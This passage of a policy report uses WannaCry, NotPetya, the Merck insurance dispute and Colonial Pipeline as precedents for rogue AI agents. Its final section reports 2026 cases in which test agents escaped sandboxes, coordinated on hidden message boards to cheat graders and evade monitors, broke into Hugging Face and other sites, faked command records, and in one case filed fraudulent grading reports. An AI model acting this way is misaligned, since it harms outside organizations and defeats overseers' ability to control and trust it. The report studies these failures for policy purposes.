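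### Blaming the NSA, Microsoft and the victims

Two days after WannaCry appeared, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the NSA's loss of the exploit was like the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen. Smith wanted governments to report software flaws to the companies that make the software rather than keep them for their own use. Speaking for the White House, Bossert replied that the culprits were those who had turned the flaw into ransomware.

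Microsoft had written the faulty code, though. It had ended free support for Windows XP in 2014 and at first gave the 2017 fix for XP only to customers who paid for extended support. It released the fix to everyone once WannaCry was spreading.

Most infected machines ran newer versions of Windows whose owners could have installed the fix for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO* reports that a central NHS body had sent hospitals urgent alerts about the fix in March and April 2017. The National Audit Office found that the health department was warned about cyberattacks a year before WannaCry but did not formally reply until two months after the attack. The Scientific American essay *WannaCry Report Shows NHS Chiefs Knew of Security Danger* blamed senior managers rather than the local trusts.

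Earlier disclosure by the NSA would have helped, but perhaps less than Smith implied, because many organizations had not installed the fix two months after its release. Despite WannaCry's enormous publicity, some machines were still unpatched when NotPetya struck less than seven weeks later.

The argument did change how the US government handles such flaws. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. In November 2017 the White House published a charter naming the agencies and the factors they must weigh, such as how many people use the software and how likely others are to find the flaw. The charter mainly made the process more open. The NSA continued to run the secretariat, and agencies could skip the process for flaws they had learned of under confidentiality agreements. The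 PATCH Act, a bill to put the process into law, did not pass. The first public figures, for 2023, included the number of flaws disclosed, 39, but not the number withheld.

In February 2017, before either attack, Smith had called for a Digital Geneva Convention, in which governments would promise not to attack civilian infrastructure or technology companies, and to report software flaws instead of stockpiling them. An independent body, loosely modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks and publish evidence of who was responsible.

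On Kingdon's account, a finished proposal followed by two dramatic events should have had a reasonable chance of being adopted. No treaty resulted, probably because the governments that needed to sign it would have lost weapons by doing so. In 2018, 34 technology companies promised not to help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses, and France launched a nonbinding declaration called the Paris Call.

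### Merck and its insurers

Merck had 26 property insurance policies that covered "all risks", including damage to data, except those specifically excluded. One exclusion was for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its military or its agents. Most of the insurers cited this exclusion and refused to pay. Kroll, a consultant the insurers had hired, concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind NotPetya.

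By the time of the appeal, eight insurers were still contesting about $699 million. They argued that "hostile" covered anything a government did out of ill will. A New Jersey trial court rejected this in December 2021, noting that insurers had known about cyberattacks for years and had not changed the wording. The appeals court agreed in May 2023. New Jersey courts interpret exclusions narrowly, and the judges held that this one required military action, so it did not apply to an attack on an accounting software company and its customers, whether a government or a private actor was behind it.

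The courts therefore never had to decide who was responsible for NotPetya. The law firm Kennedys argued in *What is Hostile or Warlike?* that the trial court was wrong because it added an undefined idea of "traditional" warfare to the policy and ignored the word "hostile". This argument has some merit, because the exclusion expressly applied in peacetime. But an insurer that wanted to exclude cyberattacks could easily have said so in the policy.

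Merck and the insurers settled in January 2024, just before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). The insurance data company Zywave noted that the food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with Zurich Insurance in October 2022. Because both cases settled, no higher court has ruled on the question.

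Insurers had meanwhile rewritten their policies. From March 31, 2023, Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell cyber cover, required new standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks, according to Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023). The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents those insurers, offered several model clauses. The strictest, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), excludes every state cyber operation. *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023) excludes only operations that are part of a war or that seriously damage a country's security or essential services. If the damage occurs outside a war, the clause still covers computers located outside the damaged country.

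It isn't clear whether the milder clause would have covered Merck's losses. Its American computers were outside Ukraine, which would have helped its claim. But Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict since 2014, so an insurer could have argued that NotPetya was part of a war, in which case the computers' location wouldn't have mattered.

The clauses also had to allow for slow attribution. An earlier version from the Lloyd's Market Association relied mainly on whether the government of the country where the computer was located had blamed another state. The 2023 versions let the insurer and the policyholder use any reasonable evidence. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) provides that if a government takes unreasonably long to attribute an attack, the insurer may prove its case by other means.

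### How the exclusions would apply to a rogue agent

These exclusions would not apply to a self-sustaining agent with no state behind it. The model clauses define a cyber operation as the use of a computer "by, at the direction of, or under the control of a state", and the insurer has to prove the state's involvement. In the disruptive outbreak, nobody knows who launched the first agent, so the insurer probably could not prove it.

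The clauses' definition of war would not help the insurer either, because the 2023 versions require armed conflict involving physical force. The definition does include rebellion and usurpation of power, and Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) suggested that similar wording might cover a group such as Hamas, which an American court had declined to treat as a sovereign power. The case would be harder if a state launched an agent and then lost control of it. A hospital could argue that copies acting on their own months later were no longer under anyone's direction, and its insurer could reply that the state had started the operation.

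Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the policy must still cover the loss. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) explains that cover often depends on terms such as "unauthorized access". An agent that broke into a hospital would meet that test, but a company's own agent might not if it used access the company had given it. Merck's policies covered some business losses only if they resulted from a malicious act directed at Merck. An agent that crashed a hospital's computers while searching for processors might not be acting maliciously or targeting anyone in particular.

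For now, most insurers are clarifying their policies rather than excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Some are discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many companies. Life Insurance International described draft terms from Beazley and QBE that would cap payments for certain AI losses at about 10% of a policy's value. Beazley said no active policy contained the terms, and QBE said its cyber policies would still fully cover conventional incidents involving AI. Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026) reported on research that found most American insurers had stated no position.

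Insurers would probably pay for a $15 million outbreak. A much larger one could lead them to limit cover for damage by rogue agents, as they did for state-backed attacks after NotPetya. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Lloyd's, 2024) acknowledges that state-backed attacks are not the only source of losses big enough to threaten many insurers at once. If insurers did limit cover, businesses would bear more of the cost and have a much stronger reason to lobby for government action.

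### GovAI's estimate of the risk from AI-enabled worms

Halstead and Righetti used the 2017 attacks to estimate how much AI might add to the danger of worms that damage data. They think the main obstacle to building such a worm is developing an "elite exploit", one that, like EternalBlue, takes over a machine without any action by the user, gives the attacker extensive control, and works on more than ten million systems. The leak of EternalBlue from the NSA removed that obstacle in 2017, and two states used the exploit within about two months.

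Their model divides possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class *i*, it multiplies the chance that its members could launch such a worm by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to:

pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

The chance of at least one attack in a year is then:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying P by the likely damage gives the expected damage from the first attack. If P were 20% and an attack would cause $10 billion in damage, the expected damage would be $2 billion a year. The formula treats the classes as independent, which is a simplification because North Korea and Russia both used tools from the same leak.

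Halstead and Righetti got the numbers from their own estimates and from a survey they ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, to compare a world where AI stopped improving with one where anyone could download AI models that enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The study puts the number of moderately skilled hackers at 10,000 to 100,000, so at least 2,500 people would gain an ability that mainly states have now.

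With that much help from AI, the model's expected damage from the first attack rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. They thought keeping AI models behind safeguards or giving defenders a four-month head start would help, but they disagreed about how much.

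These are rough guesses from a small group. The first round, in July and August 2025, had 13 superforecasters and 8 experts, and only 4 experts took part in the second. Halstead and Righetti supplied the model's damage figures themselves and chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. Respondents could not discuss their answers with one another.

The survey also predates Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was far better at developing exploits. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this much help by 2031, and the median superforecaster by 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They do not think the threshold has been met, because Anthropic has not released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards against its use for hacking.

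The study has a more basic limit for predicting an AI outbreak, because it leaves out worms that can change their own code after release. This excludes the Toronto worm and would exclude most self-sustaining agents. A worm that can change its code can look for a different weakness on each machine, so it might not need an elite exploit.

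## Ransomware and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown: a tolerated crime becomes a security issue

By 2021 ransomware had been a common crime for years, and governments had mostly left victims to deal with it. In May of that year a criminal gang called DarkSide locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut its pipeline for five days, and drivers queued for gasoline. Within three weeks the US government had issued its first compulsory cybersecurity rules for pipelines.

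### How paying a ransom became routine

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money for the key. Many gangs now also steal the files and threaten to publish them. WannaCry spread indiscriminately, but most later gangs broke into one organization at a time and demanded a ransom it could afford. They also divided the work. DarkSide's developers supplied the software to "affiliates", who broke into the victims' networks and kept 75% to 90% of each ransom.

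Victims came to rely on specialists of their own, including insurers and negotiators. In 2018 Atlanta refused a demand for about $51,000 and spent millions of dollars on recovery. A year later Lake City, Florida, paid a ransom of about $460,000, and its insurer covered all but $10,000. An insurer that compared the two cases would often prefer to pay. Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims, writes in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) that many organizations in 2020 and 2021 saw payment as a practical way to end the matter. Trent argues in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (2026) that insurance, recovery services and quiet payments turned extortion into a lasting business.

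Spam became normal because it did each person so little harm, but ransomware could cost one company millions. Victims' silence better explains why people tolerated it, since each attack looked like a private misfortune. Paying also made sense for most victims, even though the money helped finance attacks on others.

### Why this attack was different

DarkSide's affiliate got into Colonial's network with a stolen password for an old remote-access account that had no second login step. The attackers are not known to have reached the systems that run the pipeline, but Colonial shut it down because it could not be sure they hadn't. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, approved a payment of 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, but the gang's decryption tool was so slow that the company relied largely on its own backups.

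More than 10,000 gas stations ran out of fuel, and the average price passed $3 a gallon for the first time since 2014. Panic buying by the public caused much of the shortage.

An earlier case suggests how much this visibility mattered. In February 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) disclosed that ransomware had stopped a natural gas pipeline for about two days. CISA did not name the operator, consumers noticed nothing, and the government responded with advice. Severity alone was also not enough to prompt a stronger response. In September 2020 ransomware disabled computers across Universal Health Services, a chain with about 400 hospitals and clinics, some of them for weeks, but the federal government did not adopt a comparable set of measures.

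Officials also had proposals ready when Colonial shut down, much as Kingdon's account predicts. The Ransomware Task Force, a group of companies, officials and researchers, had published 48 recommendations on April 29, eight days before the attack. They included an international coalition, mandatory reporting of ransom payments and tighter control of cryptocurrency exchanges. A congressional commission had recommended an incident-reporting law in March 2020. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity on May 12, the day the pipeline restarted, but officials had been drafting it since the discovery of SolarWinds, a Russian spying operation that entered government networks through a software update. Most of the order concerned federal agencies and their suppliers, and it would have done little for a private pipeline company.

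The FBI named DarkSide as the culprit within three days, whereas governments had taken seven months to blame North Korea for WannaCry.

### What the government did, and how binding it was

| Date | Measure | Force |
|---|---|---|
| May 27, 2021 | First pipeline security directive | Binding on operators of critical pipelines |
| June 7, 2021 | Recovery of 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin | Seizure under a court warrant |
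| July 20, 2021 | Second pipeline directive | Binding, with specific protections required |
| September 21, 2021 | Sanctions on the cryptocurrency exchange Suex | Binding on Americans |
| October 13–14, 2021 | First meeting of the Counter Ransomware Initiative | Voluntary |
| March 15, 2022 | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Reporting duties wait for a final rule |

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), known for screening airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security. It had relied on voluntary guidelines, but an existing law let it issue urgent directives without the usual public consultation. The first directive required operators to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours and appoint a security coordinator who could be reached at any time. After operators complained that the second was too rigid, TSA rewrote it in July 2022 to specify results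 instead of methods. The directives have to be renewed regularly, and TSA proposed permanent rules only in November 2024.

The Justice Department recovered 85% of the bitcoin, but the price had fallen, so the recovered coins were worth about $2.3 million, roughly half of what Colonial had paid.

Suex was the first cryptocurrency exchange that the US Treasury put under sanctions. Chatex followed in November 2021 and Garantex in April 2022. Garantex kept operating for almost three more years, until police in several countries seized its servers. (The Treasury later tried sanctions on cryptocurrency software as well, which proved legally harder.)

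More than 30 countries and the European Union attended the first meeting of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, and it had 68 members by late 2024. Members share information, help one another respond to attacks and coordinate pressure on the gangs' finances. In 2023 about 40 of them pledged that their national governments would not pay ransoms. The initiative cannot compel anyone to do anything, and it does not include Russia, where many of the gangs are based. Russia did arrest members of another gang, REvil, in January 2022, after Biden had pressed President Vladimir Putin about ransomware. Cooperation between the two countries broke down when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

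Congress passed the reporting law because of concerns after SolarWinds and Colonial, and the invasion of Ukraine added urgency, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The law will require companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA completes a rule saying who is covered. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the agency missed its October 2025 deadline and sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026. The rule was still pending there on November 10, so five and a half years after the shutdown the law did not yet require any company to report.

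Many comments on the draft rule asked CISA to narrow it. This is a common risk of leaving the details until later, because the affected companies continue to follow the issue after the public has stopped.

### Ransoms and attacks moved apart

The table combines yearly totals from *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), with Chainalysis estimates from several years. FinCEN counts suspicious transactions that American financial institutions report, and Chainalysis traces cryptocurrency payments worldwide.

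| Year | Payments, Chainalysis | Payments, FinCEN | Incidents, FinCEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | At least $694 million | Under $500 million | Not given |
| 2021 | $983 million | Nearly $1 billion | 1,403 |
| 2022 | $567 million | About $620 million | 1,206 |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | 1,512 |
| 2024 | $892 million | $734 million | 1,476 |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | Not published | Not published |

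Both sets of figures are rough. Chainalysis raises its totals as it identifies more of the gangs' accounts. Koven (2022), testifying to the Senate for the company, gave a figure of $712 million for 2021, but IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story* reported later figures that imply $983 million for that year. FinCEN includes attempted payments, and its yearly figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to about $2.5 billion, although it gives the three-year total as "more than $2.1 billion".

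Payments fell sharply in the year after the Colonial shutdown. The new policies may have helped, but the war in Ukraine also disrupted gangs with Russian and Ukrainian members that year, and both payments and incidents reached new highs in 2023. FinCEN links the fall in 2024 to police operations against two large gangs, ALPHV and LockBit.

Chainalysis found in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) that ransomware payments fell 8% in 2025, while the number of victims that gangs claimed rose 50%. The share of victims who paid dropped from 63.8% in 2024 to 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Better backups let more organizations restore their systems without a decryption key, and many no longer believe a gang's promise to delete stolen data.

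The claims come from the gangs' own websites, which list victims to pressure them into paying. Some entries are false or old. The lists can also grow even when attacks don't increase, because gangs mostly name victims who refuse to pay. If the number of organizations attacked stays at 100 but the number that pay falls from 60 to 30, the list could grow from 40 names to 70.

Even so, the security company Check Point found a record 2,830 listed victims in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). The number of active groups rose from 91 to 117 in three months. Another tracker, Comparitech, counted 2,627 attacks in the same quarter (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*).

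*The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (Coveware, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of the cases Coveware handled that quarter ended without a payment. The security company GuidePoint had a similar result in its own negotiations, where about six of 29 clients paid, though that is a very small sample (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*).

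Ransoms are a poor measure of the harm from ransomware. Chainalysis puts the economic damage from the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at about $2.5 billion, three times the total ransom payments it traced worldwide that year.

### Change Healthcare did more harm and changed less

On February 21, 2024, an ALPHV affiliate attacked Change Healthcare with ransomware. Change Healthcare is a subsidiary of UnitedHealth that passes claims and payments between American insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. As at Colonial, the attackers got in by using a stolen password on a remote-access system with no second login step. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, so some people paid full price for medicines or went without. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported direct effects on patient care. The disruption lasted weeks, and some services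 were affected for months.

UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom. The leaders of the ALPHV gang apparently kept all of it and disappeared. A second gang then demanded more money for the same data, which covered about 190 million people. The attack cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion in 2024.

The government responded mainly by advancing payments to hospitals and doctors whose claims were stuck. UnitedHealth lent providers billions more. Senators questioned the company's chief executive and introduced bills to set security standards, none of which passed that Congress. The health department proposed stricter rules in December 2024, ten months after the attack, whereas TSA had issued binding requirements for pipeline operators 20 days after the Colonial shutdown.

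The difference was partly legal, since TSA could issue orders immediately while the health department had to propose a rule and invite comments. Hospitals also opposed new penalties, reasonably arguing that the failure had occurred at a company they depended on and could not control. The harm was harder to trace to the attack. A patient turned away at a pharmacy counter might blame the pharmacist or the insurer, whereas drivers waiting in line for gasoline knew why they were there. Large ransomware attacks were also no longer new by 2024.

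The disruptive outbreak, in which AI agents shut down a regional hospital network for four days, looks more like Change Healthcare or WannaCry than Colonial. Governments would probably still respond, but they might offer mostly emergency money and help for hospitals unless some agency already had the power to order more.

### Whether to ban ransom payments

The case for banning ransom payments is that a company that pays may recover sooner but puts others at risk, because its money gives the gang the means and a reason to attack again. If nobody paid, gangs would lose most of their motive. A ban could also help victims refuse, because the gang would know they could not legally pay.

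Critics worry that, before criminals learn that lesson, a hospital without working backups might stay closed for longer and a small company might go bankrupt. Some victims would pay secretly, leaving the police with less information than they have now. If only some organizations are covered, gangs may turn to the others. Slaughter and May's *Will you have to report paying a ransom* raises this risk for British companies.

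How much a ban on ransom payments would hurt victims depends on what they are paying for. A decryption key can restore a service, although Colonial's was of little use. A promise to delete stolen data is worth much less, as UnitedHealth discovered. Coveware describes a leak of the Silent Ransom Group's internal messages that identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret. A ban limited to payments for silence would therefore do victims relatively little harm, though gangs might respond by going back to encrypting files.

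North Carolina barred state agencies and local governments from paying ransoms in November 2021, and Florida did so in July 2022. Attacks on public bodies in both states continued. In 2024 a gang published data stolen from Florida's health department, which could not legally pay. No convincing study has shown that either ban reduced attacks. This is weak evidence against a national ban, because public bodies in two states provide too little of the gangs' income to make the gangs change their methods, and many attackers choose victims whose systems are easy to enter.

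Britain plans to go further and ban ransom payments by the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure, the government said on December 3, 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). Medium and large organizations would have to report attacks within 72 hours. Parliament still has to pass the measures, which are part of the National Security Bill.

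The UK's plan to ban some ransomware payments is weaker than earlier versions. According to Martin (2026), *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, ministers had promised to develop a system in which victims outside the ban would notify officials before paying, so that the government could block some payments. The announcement did not mention this system. The government also won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators covered, so it is hard to see how a gang would know whom to avoid. The ban's deterrent effect is untested, according to Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting*, and a critical service that cannot pay might be out of action for longer.

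If self-sustaining AI agents relied on extortion for income, an effective ban could stop them from covering their costs, but it would do little about agents that stole their computing power and needed hardly any income.

### An interruption more than an end

The Colonial shutdown changed how the US government responded to ransomware. Before May 2021 the government treated it mainly as a matter for the police and the victims' insurers. Afterwards it used sanctions, diplomacy and binding orders, and it kept using sanctions and binding orders after Biden left office. Downs expected programs created at the height of alarm to outlast the alarm, and the pipeline directives and the Counter Ransomware Initiative have both done so.

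Companies and the public, though, soon came to treat ransomware as routine again. Gangs claim several hundred victims a month, and few of those attacks make national news. A smaller share of victims now pay, which is progress, but the decline came mostly after 2023. It is probably due more to backups and to gangs breaking their promises to victims who paid than to anything Congress did in response to Colonial.

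The gangs adapted as well. After the attack, DarkSide said that it wanted money and did not mean to cause problems for society. Within a week it announced it was closing. Some criminal forums banned advertisements for ransomware. But the FBI later linked many of the developers and money launderers for ALPHV, another ransomware gang, to DarkSide. After the FBI disrupted ALPHV in December 2023, the gang's administrator encouraged affiliates to attack hospitals, and the Change Healthcare attack came two months later.

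Public alarm restrained the criminals directly for a time, because they realized they had attracted too much attention. Conficker's operators may have abandoned their botnet for the same reason. A scattered population of AI agents might have no leader to make that decision, and the agents might not know that the public was alarmed.

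## The 2026 OpenAI breach of Hugging Face and the dispute over its meaning

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI model host Hugging Face. Nine days passed before OpenAI realized the agents were its own. They ran on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could stop them by ending the test, so they were not self-sustaining and the breach was not an outbreak. But people had to decide whom to blame for an attack that no human had ordered, as they would after an outbreak.

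### From the first warnings to OpenAI's admission

In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses on its public products, to measure the limits of its models' abilities. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

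Agents had already begun leaving one another messages during training in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw some of this in late May, along with forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the run, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed a shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

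Some agents reached the public internet on July 8. On July 9, in a more serious escape, an agent that had taken control of the machine confining it got past OpenAI's network controls. From July 11 to 13, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and read a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models.

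*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on an unauthorized message board and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI (2026) said at first that they had broken in to get the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already work out the answers and mostly wanted to learn about the automatic grader, which they expected to reject any answer obtained by cheating. The grader did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

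Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 19, OpenAI began investigating an alert about suspicious activity inside its own network, and the investigation led to Hugging Face a day later. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on July 21.

### An attacker nobody could identify

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions and could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried them out. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know which model was behind them. Hugging Face considered two possibilities: someone had tricked a commercial model into ignoring its rules, or someone was running an open-weight model that had none. Neither possibility involved a company's test going wrong. Hugging Face named no suspect and reported the attack to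 the police.

*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) reports that Hugging Face suspected a leading AI company because the attack was so sophisticated, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't hint at this. News coverage didn't mention the suspicion either. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the breach as a shift from hackers using AI to AI running the operation, and a reader would probably have pictured a criminal behind it.

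The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, in which it had also found the address of an OpenAI server. That address alone would have been weak evidence, since hackers often work through other people's computers.

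Nine days was much shorter than the months governments needed after WannaCry, but that speed depended on an owner that kept detailed records, noticed a problem and was willing to admit it.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers instead.

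### What other developers found when they looked

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three real organizations. The earliest incident dated from April. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

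Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment, since Claude had been told that it had no internet access and that everything was a simulation. This reasonably explains how Claude got online, but is less convincing as an explanation of what it did next. In all four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. A newer research model did stop once it realized its target was real.

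Meta said that in a similar case Irregular, a contractor helping with its tests, had wrongly given a model internet access (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic's three cases involved the same mistake by the same contractor, so the two companies' disclosures are not independent evidence of how often this happens. The UK AI Security Institute then published its report on Claude Mythos 5 on August 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a badly configured test cannot explain its unauthorized actions.

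By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its models, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". The latest case, from October 6, involved a model that OpenAI used to grade other models, which tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. (An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, which the government learned of only in September.)

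Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. According to The Decoder, METR had also documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions in a report published in May, before the breach. So the run of disclosures after July does not show that agents had started to misbehave more often, because companies were looking harder. Any early count of an outbreak would have the same problem, since the number of known agents would rise as people searched for them, even if the total number was steady.

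### Agents that a moderator took for spam

DseWiki is a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. On May 24, AI agents began posting lists of links there, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. A moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and removed them as spam. In the week from June 16, the agents made about 13,000 edits, sharing test answers and ways to cheat and hide from human monitors. When moderators deleted pages, one agent posted directions to a backup.

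Reports differ on how much OpenAI's agents posted to the German wiki. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits over about two months, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names in six weeks.

The moderator's reaction was sensible, since strange links on a neglected wiki are nearly always spam. But it is also a small example of how people could come to tolerate rogue agents without deciding to, because the first person to see them treated them as a familiar problem.

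Outside researchers eventually traced the agents. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses. These are weak clues, because anyone can pick a name or rent an Azure server. A better clue is that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI looked at the site.

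OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in early September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees to keep quiet. It said it had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Researchers linked OpenAI's agents to other sites too, including a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University where the agents had left somebody's access key and their own queries for FBI crime data, Fortune (2026) reported.

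### Four accounts of the breach

Some people saw the Hugging Face breach mainly as a warning about losing control of AI. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said it should be taken as a warning shot "to not make them smarter". Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI renewed a call for an international ban on superintelligent AI. OpenAI also called the breach a warning shot, but concluded that developers need better safeguards and should slow down when safeguards fall behind.

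The best evidence for this view is the agents' written reasoning. Some noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized but carried on. One held back until another agent, which had no authority over it, posted "GO". Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked records of commands. But some agents refused to take part, and most seem to have wanted a passing grade rather than lasting independence from OpenAI.

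Others blamed ordinary negligence. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick, a law professor, concluded that the models got out because "someone left the door open". Her description fits Anthropic's tests better than OpenAI's, where the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. Still, a company testing how well its agents can hack should expect them to look for such flaws, and OpenAI had seen them do so in June.

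The best evidence of negligence came out a month after Guido and Klonick made their criticisms. OpenAI had missed or dismissed several warnings. It calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

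A hundredfold reduction is a large improvement, but it might not be enough with so many agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If there were 30,000, the 700 attackers made up 2.3%, and the reduction would still leave about seven. Even that few might matter, because a single agent started the main message board that the others joined.

A third interpretation is that the announcement was publicity. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that when OpenAI describes its models as dangerous, investors hear that they are powerful. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Klonick pointed out that the company had even enrolled Hugging Face in a program for using its models in cyber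 defense.

Some people online went further and called the attack a marketing stunt. That is very hard to believe, since Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and went to the police before OpenAI knew its models were involved. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, doubted that any benefit to OpenAI could outweigh the risk of a model that might attack other companies. If OpenAI had wanted publicity for misbehaving agents, it would also have had little reason to keep quiet about the wiki. The milder charge, that OpenAI described a failure in flattering terms, is more persuasive because its July 21 announcement called the attack unprecedented and did not mention the warnings in May and June.

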